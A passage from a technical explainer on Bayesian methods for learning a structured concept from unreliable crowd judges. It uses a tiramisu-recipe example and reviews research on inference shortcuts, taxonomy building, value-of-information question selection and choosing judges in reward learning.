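The cook's trust in the judge barely changes, falling from 0.20 to 0.19, because a cook with no view about eggs can't tell a good answer from a bad one. It falls slightly because, in the table, knowledgeable judges say "irrelevant" a little more often than ignorant ones, and "required" a little less often.

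A question about coffee has the opposite effect. Suppose earlier answers have left the cook 95% sure that coffee is required, with 4% on irrelevant and 1% on forbidden. Another judge's answer will barely change that belief, but it says a lot about the judge:

| Judge's answer about coffee | Chance of it from a knowledgeable judge | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Required" | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| "Irrelevant" | 0.22 | 0.14 |
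| "Forbidden" | 0.11 | 0.07 |

An ignorant judge answers "required", "forbidden" or "irrelevant" a third of the time each, so the cook's trust in a judge rises only after "required". "Forbidden" lowers it more than "irrelevant" because knowledgeable judges seldom make that mistake. If a judge agrees with the cook on two such settled features, the cook's trust in that judge reaches about 0.5. If this judge then says that eggs are required, the cook's belief that they are rises from 33% to 53%. The same answer from an untested judge would raise it only to 41%.

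### Why beliefs about the recipe and the judges become entangled

After the first judge said that eggs are required, the cook's trust in that judge was 0.19. This is an average over the possible rules about eggs. The probability that the judge is knowledgeable is 0.34 if eggs are required and 0.07 if they are forbidden. Separate beliefs about eggs and about the judge therefore leave out what the cook knows about how the two depend on each other.

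Suppose the same judge also says that cream is required, which gives cream a probability of 41%. The cook then finds a reliable cookbook with a page missing, and the remaining text shows only that eggs are required. The probability that cream is required rises to 47%, although nobody has said anything new about cream. If the cookbook had forbidden eggs, the probability would have fallen to 36%.

Once cream seems more likely to be required, the model gives somewhat more weight to the other judges who said it was, including their answers about rum and gelatine. Two judges who keep giving similar answers are probably of the same type, so evidence about one is also evidence about the other. After enough questions, nearly every belief depends on nearly every other.

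### Three ways to do the calculation

If the concept were known, what one judge says would reveal nothing about another judge's type, because the concept is all that connects them. Exact inference uses this fact. It treats each of the $3^n$ concepts in turn as a complete answer key, marks every judge against it, and stores the resulting trust in each judge alongside the concept's probability. (EM, in the last section, worked with one provisional key at a time.) When judge $j$ answers a question about feature $i$, the probability of the answer $e$ under concept $c$ is

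$$P(e\mid c)=\sum_t P(e\mid \theta_j=t,\,X_i=c_i)\,P(\theta_j=t\mid c)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the judge's type, $X_i$ is the true state of the feature and $c_i$ is its state in concept $c$. The cook multiplies each concept's probability by this number, rescales the total to one, and updates the trust in judge $j$ under each concept.

Without the answer-key trick, the table would need an entry for every combination of concept and judge types, and 100 judges of two types have $2^{100}$ combinations. Even with the trick, Viappiani and colleagues found exact inference practical only up to somewhere between five and ten features. With seven features and 100 judges, inference took three to four seconds per question. Each extra feature triples the work, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about six more.

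The shortcut that they call *naive Bayes* keeps one belief for each feature and one for each judge, and treats them all as independent:

$$P(X_i\mid e)\propto P(X_i)\sum_t P(e\mid X_i,\theta_j=t)\,P(\theta_j=t)$$

$$P(\theta_j\mid e)\propto P(\theta_j)\sum_z P(e\mid X_i=z,\theta_j)\,P(X_i=z)$$

The cook did these calculations by hand for eggs and coffee. They are exact for a judge's first answer, when nothing the cook has learned yet ties that judge to any feature. After that they are approximate, and the result depends on the order of the questions. Suppose a judge says that eggs are required, and other judges' answers later make this nearly certain. The approximation doesn't use those later answers to update trust in the first judge, which stays at 0.19. If the others had answered first, trust in that judge would have risen to 0.34. Exact inference gives 0.34 in either order.

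The third method, *particle sampling*, still uses answer keys, but only a sample of them. Each particle is one complete concept with its own estimate of how far to trust each judge. After each answer, the method draws a new sample, and a particle has a better chance of being drawn if it gave that answer a high probability. A concept that drops out of the sample is lost unless the method can add new ones.

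| Method | What it stores | Cost grows with | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | Every concept, with trust in each judge under that concept | $3^n\times m\times k$ | Nothing |
| Particle sampling | A sample of $l$ concepts, with the same records | $l\times m\times k$ | Concepts outside the sample |
| Naive Bayes | One belief per feature and one per judge | $n\times m$ | All dependence between these beliefs |

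Here $m$ is the number of judges and $k$ the number of types.

### The simulations

To compare the three methods, Viappiani and colleagues ran 300 simulations with five features and 100 judges, 20% of them knowledgeable. Each ignorant judge favoured some answers, but these biases cancelled out across the crowd. An answer from a randomly chosen judge was right about 41% of the time, compared with 33% for pure guessing.

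After every answer, the program recommended the recipe with the highest estimated probability of being valid, and the researchers recorded whether that recipe satisfied the true concept. All three methods chose questions and judges by the same rules, which the next section describes. Exact inference did best, but naive Bayes and sampling with 100 particles both came close and did about equally well.

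This supports the shortcut only for small problems. Five features give 243 concepts, so using 100 particles takes about 40% as much computation as exact inference. For the larger experiments, with 20 and 30 features, the researchers used naive Bayes alone and had no exact answer to compare it with. Larger concepts can have more of the dependence that the shortcut ignores.

Two simpler procedures did poorly in the same test. One asked a fixed number of judges each question, and the other asked random judges random questions and took the most common answers. Both also chose questions less effectively than the Bayesian methods did, so better pooling of answers can't explain the whole difference in performance.

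The judges were simulated, and their answers came from the kind of response model that the program assumed. The program was also given the prior from which each concept was drawn. Viappiani and colleagues called validation with user studies "of critical importance" and left it to future work.

### Does a closer approximation help with real judges?

A later experiment on separate yes/no items gives some idea of how much the choice of inference method matters with real people. *Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification* (Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings, 2019) introduced a shortcut that, like naive Bayes, keeps a separate belief for each item and each judge and handles one answer at a time. It partly fixes the order problem by regrading all of a judge's past answers using the current beliefs whenever that judge gives a new answer, but it does not change the weight those past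 answers received.

The fast version ran about as quickly as majority vote, while the other methods took far longer. A slower "sorted" version in effect runs a separate copy of the calculation for each item and processes that item's answers last, when the estimates of the judges are best. In simulations with 1,000 items and ten answers per judge, the sorted version did as well as computationally intensive Monte Carlo sampling when the program chose the most uncertain items to ask about. The fast version did worse by a steady margin.

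On five sets of real answers, the order changed. The table gives the share of items each method got wrong:

| Dataset | Answers per item | Majority vote | Monte Carlo | Fast shortcut | Sorted shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 39 | 24.1% | 34.1% | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| Ducks | 40 | 30.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% | 40.5% |
| Textual entailment (RTE) | 10 | 10.0% | 7.9% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| TEMP | 10 | 5.7% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
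| TREC | 3 | 25.7% | 30.2% | 25.1% | 23.9% |

The fast shortcut made fewer errors than Monte Carlo on every dataset, though the difference on textual entailment was only three or four items out of 800. Majority vote beat the fast shortcut on three of the five datasets. This is probably because real judges don't fit the one-accuracy model that all the Bayesian methods in the table assume, so more exact inference under that model doesn't bring the answers closer to the truth. If the same holds for concepts, a cook with real informants should worry more about getting the response model right than about making the inference exact.

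### Concepts with alternatives and exceptions

The restriction to conjunctions is a more basic problem, because a literal query can have no right answer when the concept isn't a conjunction. Suppose tiramisu needs either eggs or cream. Eggs aren't required, since a recipe can use cream instead, but they aren't irrelevant, since a recipe without cream needs them. Viappiani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that literal queries have no clear answer in general. They do have one for conjunctions, because the state of each feature doesn't depend on the others.

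Suppose, for example, that tiramisu works with eggs or with cream but fails with both. Ten judges make it with eggs, and say that eggs are required and cream is forbidden. Ten others make it with cream and say the reverse. All 20 know how to make tiramisu. With the table above and the same 0.2 chance that each judge is knowledgeable, exact inference gives each recipe a probability of 49%. Under either recipe, it wrongly classes the ten judges who make the other one as almost certainly ignorant.

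That conclusion is wrong about half the crowd, but the belief about recipes is still useful, because a cook who picks either recipe will succeed. Looking at one ingredient at a time can mislead the cook, because eggs are as likely to be required as forbidden, and so is cream. For speed, the 2011 model bases its recommendation on these separate probabilities, and it includes an ingredient when there is a tie. It would therefore recommend eggs and cream together, even though its own full belief gives that combination a 1% chance of working. Naive Bayes stores only the separate probabilities, so it can't represent the choice between two recipes.

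People do learn concepts of this kind. In a 1961 experiment, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins compared six concepts defined on three yes/no features. Each concept accepts four of the eight possible cases. A conjunction that accepts four cases must fix one feature and leave the other two free, so only one of the six concepts is a conjunction. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) reports that people found this concept the easiest, followed by an either/or rule on two features, then three concepts of about equal difficulty, and last a concept that depends on all three features in every case. Conjunctions are therefore a sensible first guess about what a judge has in mind, but considering only conjunctions would rule out five of the six concepts in the experiment.

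In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) tested how well Bayesian models predict what people conclude from examples. Some of the logical concepts they used had alternatives, such as "blue or a circle". They trained a neural network to imitate a Bayesian model of rule learning and then adjusted it using people's answers. The adjusted network predicted new answers better than the Bayesian model did, both on these logical concepts and on Shepard's six concepts. A network trained only on people's answers made the worst predictions. The rules therefore capture much of how people think, but people also depart from them in ways that a network can learn to predict.

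Those departures matter for the response model because the 2011 model assumes that knowledgeable judges make mistakes independently, which fails if most people overlook the same rule. In another of Lake and colleagues' tasks, people saw a few numbers that a hidden program had produced and judged which others it might produce. Given 66 and 78, the Bayesian model assigned a probability of 0.53 to "multiples of 6", a rule that people largely overlooked or found unconvincing.

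Viappiani and colleagues believed that their model could handle more general concepts, but warned that the meaning of the questions, the form of the belief and the inference would need care. One could ask conditional questions, such as whether eggs are needed if there is no cream, but the number of possible conditions grows quickly. Membership queries mean the same thing whatever the rule, but they require more work from the judge.

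### Hierarchies built by real crowds

The closest tests with real people use hierarchies, another kind of structured concept. For example, a shop's hierarchy might place saucepans under pots and pots under kitchenware. As with the recipe, the judges' answers have to fit together into one structure, and no judge needs to know all of it.

*Crowdsourcing Multi-Label Classification for Taxonomy Creation* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2013) improved an earlier system called CASCADE. CASCADE asks workers which labels apply to each item, then places one label under another if most of the items with the first label also have the second. In the test, 15 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace voted on each pairing of an item with a label, for 100 items and 33 labels, at a total cost of $300.

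These workers said "yes" to 76% of the labels that applied and "no" to 98% of those that didn't, so a "yes" multiplies the odds that a label applies by 38, while a "no" divides them by only about 4. If the errors are independent, three "yes" votes and two "no" votes multiply the odds by about 3,300. CASCADE still rejected labels with that split, because it required four "yes" votes out of five.

The improved system, DELUGE, also learned which labels tend to go together. A vote that an item is a person makes "actor" more likely and "location" less likely. For the first 47 votes on each item, this gave significantly better results than treating the labels as independent, but the difference then faded. This result with real answers supports keeping a joint belief about the parts when answers are scarce. The test didn't cover learning about individual judges, because Bragg and colleagues used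 the same two error rates for everyone.

The main result was that DELUGE needed about 16 votes per item to reach an F-score of 76%, while CASCADE used 165 to reach 75%. The F-score combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the system finds. The comparison somewhat overstates DELUGE's advantage, because CASCADE's threshold was a poor choice for these workers. Lowering the threshold to three votes out of five, and stopping as soon as the outcome was certain, gave CASCADE an F-score of 84% with 102 votes per item.

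Sun, Fox and colleagues (2015), in *Building Hierarchies of Concepts via Crowdsourcing*, went further and kept a belief over entire hierarchies. With $N$ concepts below a fixed root there are $(N+1)^{N-1}$ possible trees, which is 1,296 for five concepts and about 2.4 billion for ten. Their model gives each possible link from a parent to a child a weight $W$, and makes the probability of a tree $T$ proportional to the product of its weights:

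$$P(T\mid W)=\frac{\prod_{(i,j)\in T}W_{ij}}{\sum_{T'}\prod_{(i,j)\in T'}W_{ij}}$$

A standard theorem about graphs lets the program compute the sum in the denominator without listing the trees, so it can calculate the probability of any link directly.

The choice of question again trades off what judges can answer against what is easy to calculate. An *edge question* asks whether orange comes directly below fruit. If wrong answers occur at rate $\gamma$, a "yes" simply multiplies the weight of that link by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, as for a single yes/no question. But the right answer depends on whether the hierarchy also contains "citrus fruit", which a judge may not know. A *path question* asks only whether an orange is a type of fruit, and the answer is the same whatever else the hierarchy contains. Sun and colleagues chose path questions and accepted the harder calculation. After each answer,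 their program samples trees, typically 10,000, reweights them by how well they fit the answer, and looks for new link weights that match the reweighted sample.

They compared their method with DELUGE on its 33 labels, using the expert-built WordNet hierarchy as the answer key. They scored each method by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 if the method assigns every true link a higher probability than every false one.

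| System | Votes | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DELUGE | 1,600 | 0.79 |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,600 | 0.82 |
| DELUGE | 49,500 | 0.82 |
| Sun and colleagues | 6,000 | 0.97 |

The two systems performed almost equally well at 1,600 votes, but DELUGE hardly improved after that. Once the labels are accurate, more votes on items can't help much, because two labels may often occur together without one belonging under the other. The new method's questions were directly about the relationships between labels, so its advantage probably comes as much from the questions as from the Bayesian belief.

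Sun and colleagues also built hierarchies of body parts, kitchen products and foods, with eight Mechanical Turk workers answering each question. Their program took the majority answer and used the share of dissenters as the error rate for that question. A split of seven to one therefore multiplied the odds in favor of the majority answer by 7. Treating the workers as independent judges, each right seven times in eight, would have multiplied those odds by more than 100,000. The smaller multiplier keeps a divided crowd from producing a confident answer, but the program did not estimate how reliable each worker was.

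They judged these three hierarchies by inspection, without a numerical score, and most of the links made sense. The clearest mistake was in the body-part tree, which placed the thumb and the ring finger directly under the upper body instead of under the hand. Only one worker in eight had agreed that a ring finger is part of an arm. In a tree, if the hand is part of the arm, then so is everything that is part of the hand, but people don't seem to use "part of" so strictly. The workers' individual answers were reasonable, but assuming that they must form a tree led to an error, much as assuming a conjunction did with the two tiramisu recipes.

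Other doubtful links reflected real uncertainty about the words. The most probable food hierarchy placed tomato under fruit, but there was also a substantial probability that it belonged under vegetable. Workers were similarly divided over whether the wrist is part of the arm or the hand.

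## Choosing what to ask and whom to ask

Besides learning from answers, the cook has to decide which questions to pay for and who should answer them. Viappiani and colleagues wanted to learn just enough about the concept to choose a recipe that will probably work. If the cook can't buy gelatine, or is already almost sure that tiramisu doesn't contain it, another answer about gelatine won't change the choice of recipe.

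### Recommending a recipe under uncertainty

To tell whether an answer would help, the cook first needs a rule for acting on an incomplete belief. The 2011 model recommends the configuration with the highest probability of satisfying the concept:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\sum_{c\,:\,x\text{ satisfies }c}P(c)$$

This recipe doesn't have to fit the single most probable concept. One that satisfies many fairly probable concepts can be a safer choice. With 20 features, the exact calculation would mean checking about a million recipes against 3.5 billion concepts, so Viappiani and colleagues work with one feature at a time. Let $p_i^+$ be the probability that including feature $i$ is acceptable, because it is either required or irrelevant. Let $p_i^-$ be the probability that leaving it out is acceptable, because it is either forbidden or irrelevant. Then

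$$P(x\text{ works})\approx\prod_i (p_i^+)^{x_i}(p_i^-)^{1-x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the recipe includes the feature and 0 if it doesn't. When nothing limits the choice of ingredients, the cook can maximise each factor separately by including every ingredient that is at least as likely to be required as forbidden. The product ignores how features depend on each other, hence the failed recipe with both eggs and cream.

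A budget ties the choices together, because money spent on coffee isn't available for cream. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the problem becomes an *integer program*, a kind of optimisation that standard software can solve:

$$\max_{x_i\in\{0,1\}}\ \sum_i x_i\log\frac{p_i^+}{p_i^-}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i a_ix_i\le b$$

Here $a_i$ is the cost of ingredient $i$ and $b$ is the budget. Suppose the cook has £6 and these beliefs:

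| Ingredient | Required | Irrelevant | Forbidden | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | £6 |
| Eggs | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | £3 |
| Cream | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | £3 |

A recipe with all three ingredients would work with probability 0.65, but it costs £12. Coffee alone would work with probability $0.9\times0.4\times0.5=0.18$, and eggs and cream without coffee with probability $0.3\times0.8\times0.9=0.216$. The cook should therefore leave out coffee, even though it is the ingredient most likely to be required.

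### Which ingredient to ask about

Viappiani and colleagues compare three rules for choosing a feature. The *maximum entropy* rule picks the feature whose state is most uncertain, as measured by $-\sum_z P(X_i=z)\log P(X_i=z)$ over the three states. The *minval* rule picks the feature that the cook is least likely to set correctly, which has the smallest value of $\max(p_i^+,p_i^-)$.

Their last rule uses the *value of information*, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. For each feature, it imagines an oracle that reveals the true state, and calculates how likely the best recipe would then be to work:

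$$\text{EVPI}_i=\sum_z P(X_i=z)\,\max_x P(x\text{ works}\mid X_i=z)$$

EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information. Strictly, the gain is this number minus the cook's current chance of success, but that chance is the same for every feature, so subtracting it doesn't change which one ranks first.

Consider a recipe with two uncertain ingredients, B and C:

| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Required | 0.5 | 0.45 |
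| Irrelevant | 0 | 0.5 |
| Forbidden | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Chance of setting it correctly now | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Chance of success after learning its state | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The maximum entropy rule picks C, even though most of the uncertainty about C is whether it is required or irrelevant, and including it is right either way. The cook's current chance of success is $0.5\times0.95=0.475$. Learning the state of B would double it to 0.95, while learning the state of C would raise it only to 0.5.

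Minval and EVPI both pick B, and they always agree when nothing restricts the recipe and the cook uses the product approximation. Learning a feature's state changes that feature's factor in the product to 1 and leaves the other factors unchanged. The largest gain therefore comes from asking about the feature with the smallest factor, which is the one minval picks.

With a budget, minval and EVPI can disagree. In the £6 example, eggs have the lowest chance of being set correctly, at 0.8, so minval picks them. Learning the state of eggs would raise the expected chance of success from 0.216 to 0.342, but learning the state of coffee would raise it to 0.356, because coffee uses up the whole budget. EVPI accounts for this and picks coffee.

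For $n$ ingredients, the calculation takes only $n+1$ runs of the integer program, however many judges there are. For each ingredient, it uses the best affordable recipe with that ingredient and the best one without it. One of these two is always the best recipe overall, which takes a single run to find, so each ingredient requires only one more run.

Real judges can be wrong, however, so one answer is usually worth far less than the EVPI. Suppose an untested judge has a 0.2 chance of being knowledgeable and the error rates used earlier. One answer about B raises the cook's expected chance of setting it correctly from 0.50 to 0.56, whereas a perfect answer would raise it to 1. One answer about C is worth nothing, because even "forbidden" would leave C more likely to be required than forbidden. Several such answers together could still change the decision, but a rule that looks only one answer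 ahead would miss this.

### Which judge to ask

Under the *greedy* rule, the cook asks the judge who is most likely to be knowledgeable. The cook never asks the same judge the same question twice, because judges in the 2011 model repeat their answers. But with this rule the cook may never discover a better judge. The cook also learns little about whether the chosen judge is knowledgeable, because the questions concern ingredients, such as eggs, that the cook is unsure about.

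The *soft-max* rule spreads the questions more widely. The cook chooses judge $j$ with probability proportional to $e^{P(\theta_j=\text{knowledgeable})/\tau}$, where the "temperature" $\tau$ controls how strongly the cook favours trusted judges. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, one judge has trust 0.5 and 99 others have trust 0.2. The most trusted judge is then 20 times as likely to be chosen as any particular other judge, but still gets only about 17% of the questions.

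The *explore-exploit* rule chooses the question and the judge together. Most of the time, the cook asks the most trusted judge about the feature with the highest EVPI. Otherwise, the cook asks about the feature whose state is already most certain, and picks a judge by soft-max. Such a question tests the judge because the cook expects a particular answer, much like a gold question supplied by the crowd. The more the cook trusts the most trusted judge, the less often these tests occur. In the experiments, they always made up less than half of the questions, and a quarter when that judge was as likely to be knowledgeable as ignorant.

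Like EM started from the majority vote, these tests can teach the cook to trust people who share a common mistake.

### What happened in the 2011 simulations

Viappiani and colleagues tested the rules for choosing features on concepts with 30 features, over 500 runs in which half of the judges were knowledgeable. Minval did best, but maximum entropy and random choice also did reasonably well. The test may have limited the advantage of choosing features carefully, because a recipe works only if every feature is right. Even if the cook is 95% sure of each of 30 features, the whole recipe has only about a 21% chance of working, so the judges eventually have to be asked about nearly every feature.

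The experiment comparing rules for choosing judges used 20 features, with only 20% of judges knowledgeable and a penalty for each included ingredient. The greedy strategy worked very well at first, but the explore-exploit strategy overtook it after about 50 to 60 questions and stayed ahead. Both used the same rule to choose informative features, so the difference came from using some questions to test judges. A project limited to 40 questions would do better without those tests.

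The budget in this experiment was probably too generous to matter much, since it covered 80% of the cost of buying every ingredient. If ingredients are required about as often as they are forbidden, the cook will want to include roughly half of them, and their cost will exceed the budget only about once in a hundred recipes. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the method of choosing judges than for the method of handling a budget.

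Under explore-exploit, most judges answered few questions; 34 answered only one, and three answered the maximum of 20. This suits a crowd in which most people will answer only a question or two, but it makes the result depend heavily on a few judges.

How the answers are pooled still matters when the questions are well chosen. In another test with five features, the program recommended either the recipe most likely to work or one built from the judges' most common answers. The first did better, but the gap was fairly small because the questions were already about features that mattered.

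### Spending a fixed number of answers

Projects that label many separate items must also choose which item should get the next answer when the budget covers a fixed number of answers. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (Chen, Lin and Zhou, 2014) studies this choice. In its basic model, a share $\theta$ of the crowd would say "yes" to an item, and the correct label is the answer that the majority of the whole crowd would give. An item is ambiguous if $\theta$ is close to one half.

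Their example has three items, five answers already collected and money for one more. If every value of $\theta$ is equally likely beforehand, the calculation gives:

| Answers so far | Chance the label is right | After another "yes" | After a "no" | Expected gain | Gain in the better case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.688 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Yes, no | 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
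| Yes | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |

The last answer should go to the item with a tie. The prior matters because without one, no choice is best for every possible crowd. For example, if most people would say "no" to the item with a single "yes", it could be better to check that item.

A second answer to the item with a single "yes" has no expected gain because it can't improve the decision. A "yes" would confirm the label, and a "no" would create a tie, leaving "yes" as good a guess as "no".

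A program that always picks the item with the largest expected gain follows the *knowledge gradient* policy. This policy is optimal for the last answer in the budget, but it can fail badly earlier. After each tied item has received one more answer, no single answer can improve any label, so every item has an expected gain of zero. If the program then takes the first item on its list, it will spend the rest of the budget on that item, however large the budget is. Choosing at random among items with equal scores avoids this, but is often not much better than choosing at random from the start.

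Chen and colleagues propose an *optimistic* knowledge gradient, which ranks items by the larger of the gains from the two possible answers. This gain is always positive but shrinks towards zero as an item's answers accumulate, so the policy eventually asks about every item again. They prove that with an unlimited budget all the labels will be correct, meaning they match the majority of the whole crowd. They call this the minimum to expect from a good policy, and their evidence that the policy also works with small budgets comes from experiments with synthetic and real data.

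The optimistic rule also limits how many questions the program asks about items that keep getting divided answers. An item with four "yes" answers and four "no" answers scores 0.123, slightly less than the 0.125 for an item with a single answer, so the program moves on even though "yes" and "no" are still equally likely for the divided item. Finding the best plan for the whole budget would mean considering every possible sequence of answers, and the number of sequences grows too fast for this to be practical in large projects.

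An extended version models each judge's reliability and chooses the item and the judge together. Simpson and Roberts, in *Bayesian Methods for Intelligent Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing Systems*, also match judges to tasks, based on how much information each answer should provide. These methods need a service that can send a question to a particular person. Chen and colleagues describe Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a service where workers choose their own tasks, so the requester can choose the question but not the judge.

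### When a less rational judge is more informative

Asking the most reliable judge available seems like a safe default. But Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a less reliable one can be more informative. Their judges, whom they call teachers, compare two options and say which is better. If the rewards of the options differ by $d$, a judge picks the better one with probability

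$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}$$

where $\beta$ is the judge's *rationality*. A judge with $\beta=0$ guesses, and one with a very large $\beta$ almost never makes a mistake.

Suppose the cook already knows that one dessert is better than another, but not whether the difference in reward is 1 or 3. A perfectly rational judge picks the better dessert in either case, so the cook learns nothing from the answer. A judge with $\beta=1$ picks it 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. Because this judge makes more mistakes when the options are close, picking the worse dessert raises the odds that the difference is 1 by a factor of 5.7.

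We can work out which judge is best for measuring a given difference. The *Fisher information* in one answer shows how precisely many such answers would pin down $d$, and in this model it is

$$I(\beta)=\beta^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

Raising $\beta$ has two opposing effects. The judge's choices become more sensitive to small changes in $d$, which increases $\beta^2$. They also become more predictable, which reduces $p(1-p)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\beta d\tanh(\beta d/2)=2$, and so $\beta d\approx2.4$. The best judge for measuring the difference therefore picks the better option about 92% of the time. For a difference of 1, the information varies like this:

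| Rationality $\beta$ | Chance of picking the better option | Information in one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

A judge's ideal rationality, $\beta$, depends on how much the compared options differ. It is 0.8 when they differ by 3 and 24 when they differ by 0.1.

The advantage disappears when the cook doesn't yet know which option is better. If the difference is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, one answer from a perfectly rational judge settles the question, while one from a judge with $\beta=1$ leaves a 27% chance of error. Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern for bell-shaped beliefs. Higher rationality was better when the belief was centred on zero or very wide, and lower rationality could be better when the belief was narrow and already favoured one option.

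They then simulated a restaurant recommender with 21 judges whose rationality $\beta$ ranged from 0 to 4. In each of 100 runs, the program learned how much weight to give cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness from 100 comparisons between random restaurants. At each step it chose the judge whose answer would reduce its expected error most. This beat always asking the most rational judge, choosing a judge at random, and always asking one with $\beta=1$. As expected, the program began with highly rational judges and moved to less rational ones as its uncertainty about the weights shrank.

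The size of the rewards partly caused this result. Weights could be as large as 10, and cleanliness ran from 1 to 10. If cleanliness has a weight of 5, two otherwise identical restaurants three points apart in cleanliness differ in reward by 15. The best judge for measuring that difference has a rationality of only 0.16, so most of the 21 judges were too accurate to measure it well.

Each judge's rationality, $\beta$, must also be known in advance. A judge who picks the better option 88% of the time could have $\beta=1$ and see a difference of $d=2$, or have $\beta=2$ and see a difference of $d=1$, because the answers alone determine only the product $\beta d$. A program that uses the wrong $\beta$ will therefore get the size of the difference wrong, and estimating that size was the reason for asking the less rational judge.

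Above all, mistakes must become more common as the options get closer. The knowledgeable judges in the 2011 concept model err at fixed rates, so their mistakes don't reveal how strongly an ingredient is required. When judges err this way, or because they aren't paying attention, the more accurate judge is the better one to ask.

### When the size of a difference matters

If a decision depends only on the order of the options, there is no reason to measure the gaps between them. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the order isn't enough. A student can read papers from one of two conferences. At the first, 80% of papers are about applications and 20% are about theory. At the second, 20% are about applications and 80% are about benchmarks. Suppose benchmark papers have a relevance of 5 and theory papers 1. If application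 papers have a relevance of 8, the first conference is better, with an average of 6.6 against 5.6. If they have a relevance of 6, the second is better, with an average of 5.2 against 5.0. The three kinds of paper rank in the same order in both cases, so a judge who reveals only the order can't settle the choice.

In this setting the program must also decide when to ask. At each step it either recommends a conference, which earns a reward it can't observe, or asks a professor to compare two types of paper. Because it plans several steps ahead, it can ask a question now to improve many later recommendations. Barnett and colleagues' rule is the special case that looks only one question ahead, with no costs and no recommendations to make in the meantime.

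In simulations of 1,000 steps on 20 versions of the problem, this planner earned more than programs that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. A version that could decide when to ask but not whom usually failed to identify the best conference. The comparison with the fixed-period programs is hard to interpret because they learned from a professor with $\beta=0.01$, who would prefer an application paper with relevance 8 to a benchmark paper with relevance 5 only 50.75% of the time. Estimating that gap to within a point would take about 40,000 answers, so this professor is much less useful for measuring gaps than the example might suggest.

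Freedman and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated vaccine trial, with COVID-19 tests of varying cost and accuracy in place of human judges. A program that vaccinated people at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more on average than the planner, probably because it spent nothing on tests. But it never identified the best vaccine. Whether the tests are worth paying for depends on how many people will receive the chosen vaccine after the trial.

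### Choosing the comparison and the judge together

These methods mostly choose a judge for a question that someone else has picked. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose both at once, for the comparisons that companies use to train language models. Their judges can have a different rationality in each subject, so a judge might be reliable about economics and poor on music. For each possible pairing of a judge with a comparison, the program calculates

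$$\beta^2\,p(1-p)\;z^\top H^{-1}z$$

and picks the largest. The first part is the Fisher information from before. The vector $z$ describes how the two responses differ, and $H$ summarises the information already collected, so the second part is large when the responses differ in a way that earlier comparisons haven't covered. Statisticians call this a *D-optimal* design, since it maximises the determinant of the information matrix.

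Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate of the reward is as precise as possible by this measure once the number of answers is large, and they report better results than competing methods on several sets of real preference data. For the proof, they assume that each judge's rationality is known and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but in practice they estimate rationality from earlier answers.

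Later research has developed better measures of how useful a comparison is. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Shen and colleagues that uses Fisher information and compares responses to different prompts as well as to the same prompt. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves an upper bound on the number of comparisons its method needs, and this bound adapts to the difficulty of the particular problem. When no comparison has a nearly certain outcome, the bound is close to the best possible, up to a constant that depends on how certain the outcomes can be.

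A popular alternative is to ask the question whose answer has the highest *mutual information* with the unknown reward, which means the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty (entropy) about the reward the most. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses this rule for robots that ask people to compare two movements. It also lets the robot assume that a person ignored some features when answering a question, so the answer doesn't change the robot's beliefs about those features.

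Choosing questions by mutual information can waste some of them, as the maximum entropy rule did with ingredient C, by reducing uncertainty that doesn't affect the decision. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) focuses on the effect of a treatment instead of everything about doctors' preferences. Doctors compare pairs of patient outcomes, and the program picks the pair that should reveal most about that effect, averaged over the patients of interest. This is closer to learning just enough to decide, although the program still measures information about the effect and not improvement in the treatment decision.

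Choosing questions actively can also work less well than choosing them at random. In the simulations of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a program learned a person's preferences about the outcomes of working with a robot. When the outcomes had few dimensions, choosing questions by mutual information needed fewer questions than random choice. This advantage shrank as dimensions were added, and at the highest number tested, the method needed more questions than random choice. Noise in the answers increased the number of questions every method needed, but it also increased the relative advantage of active choice.

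## Learning what one person wants in that person's own terms

The cook can ask strangers about tiramisu because the right recipe doesn't depend on who is asking. But what counts as a safe car depends on the buyer. A parent with young children might mean a car with airbags and child restraints, while a keen driver might mean one with good brakes and a roll bar. If a hundred strangers call a car safe and the buyer doesn't, it isn't safe in her sense. Nobody else can correct her definition, although she may misread a question or answer carelessly.

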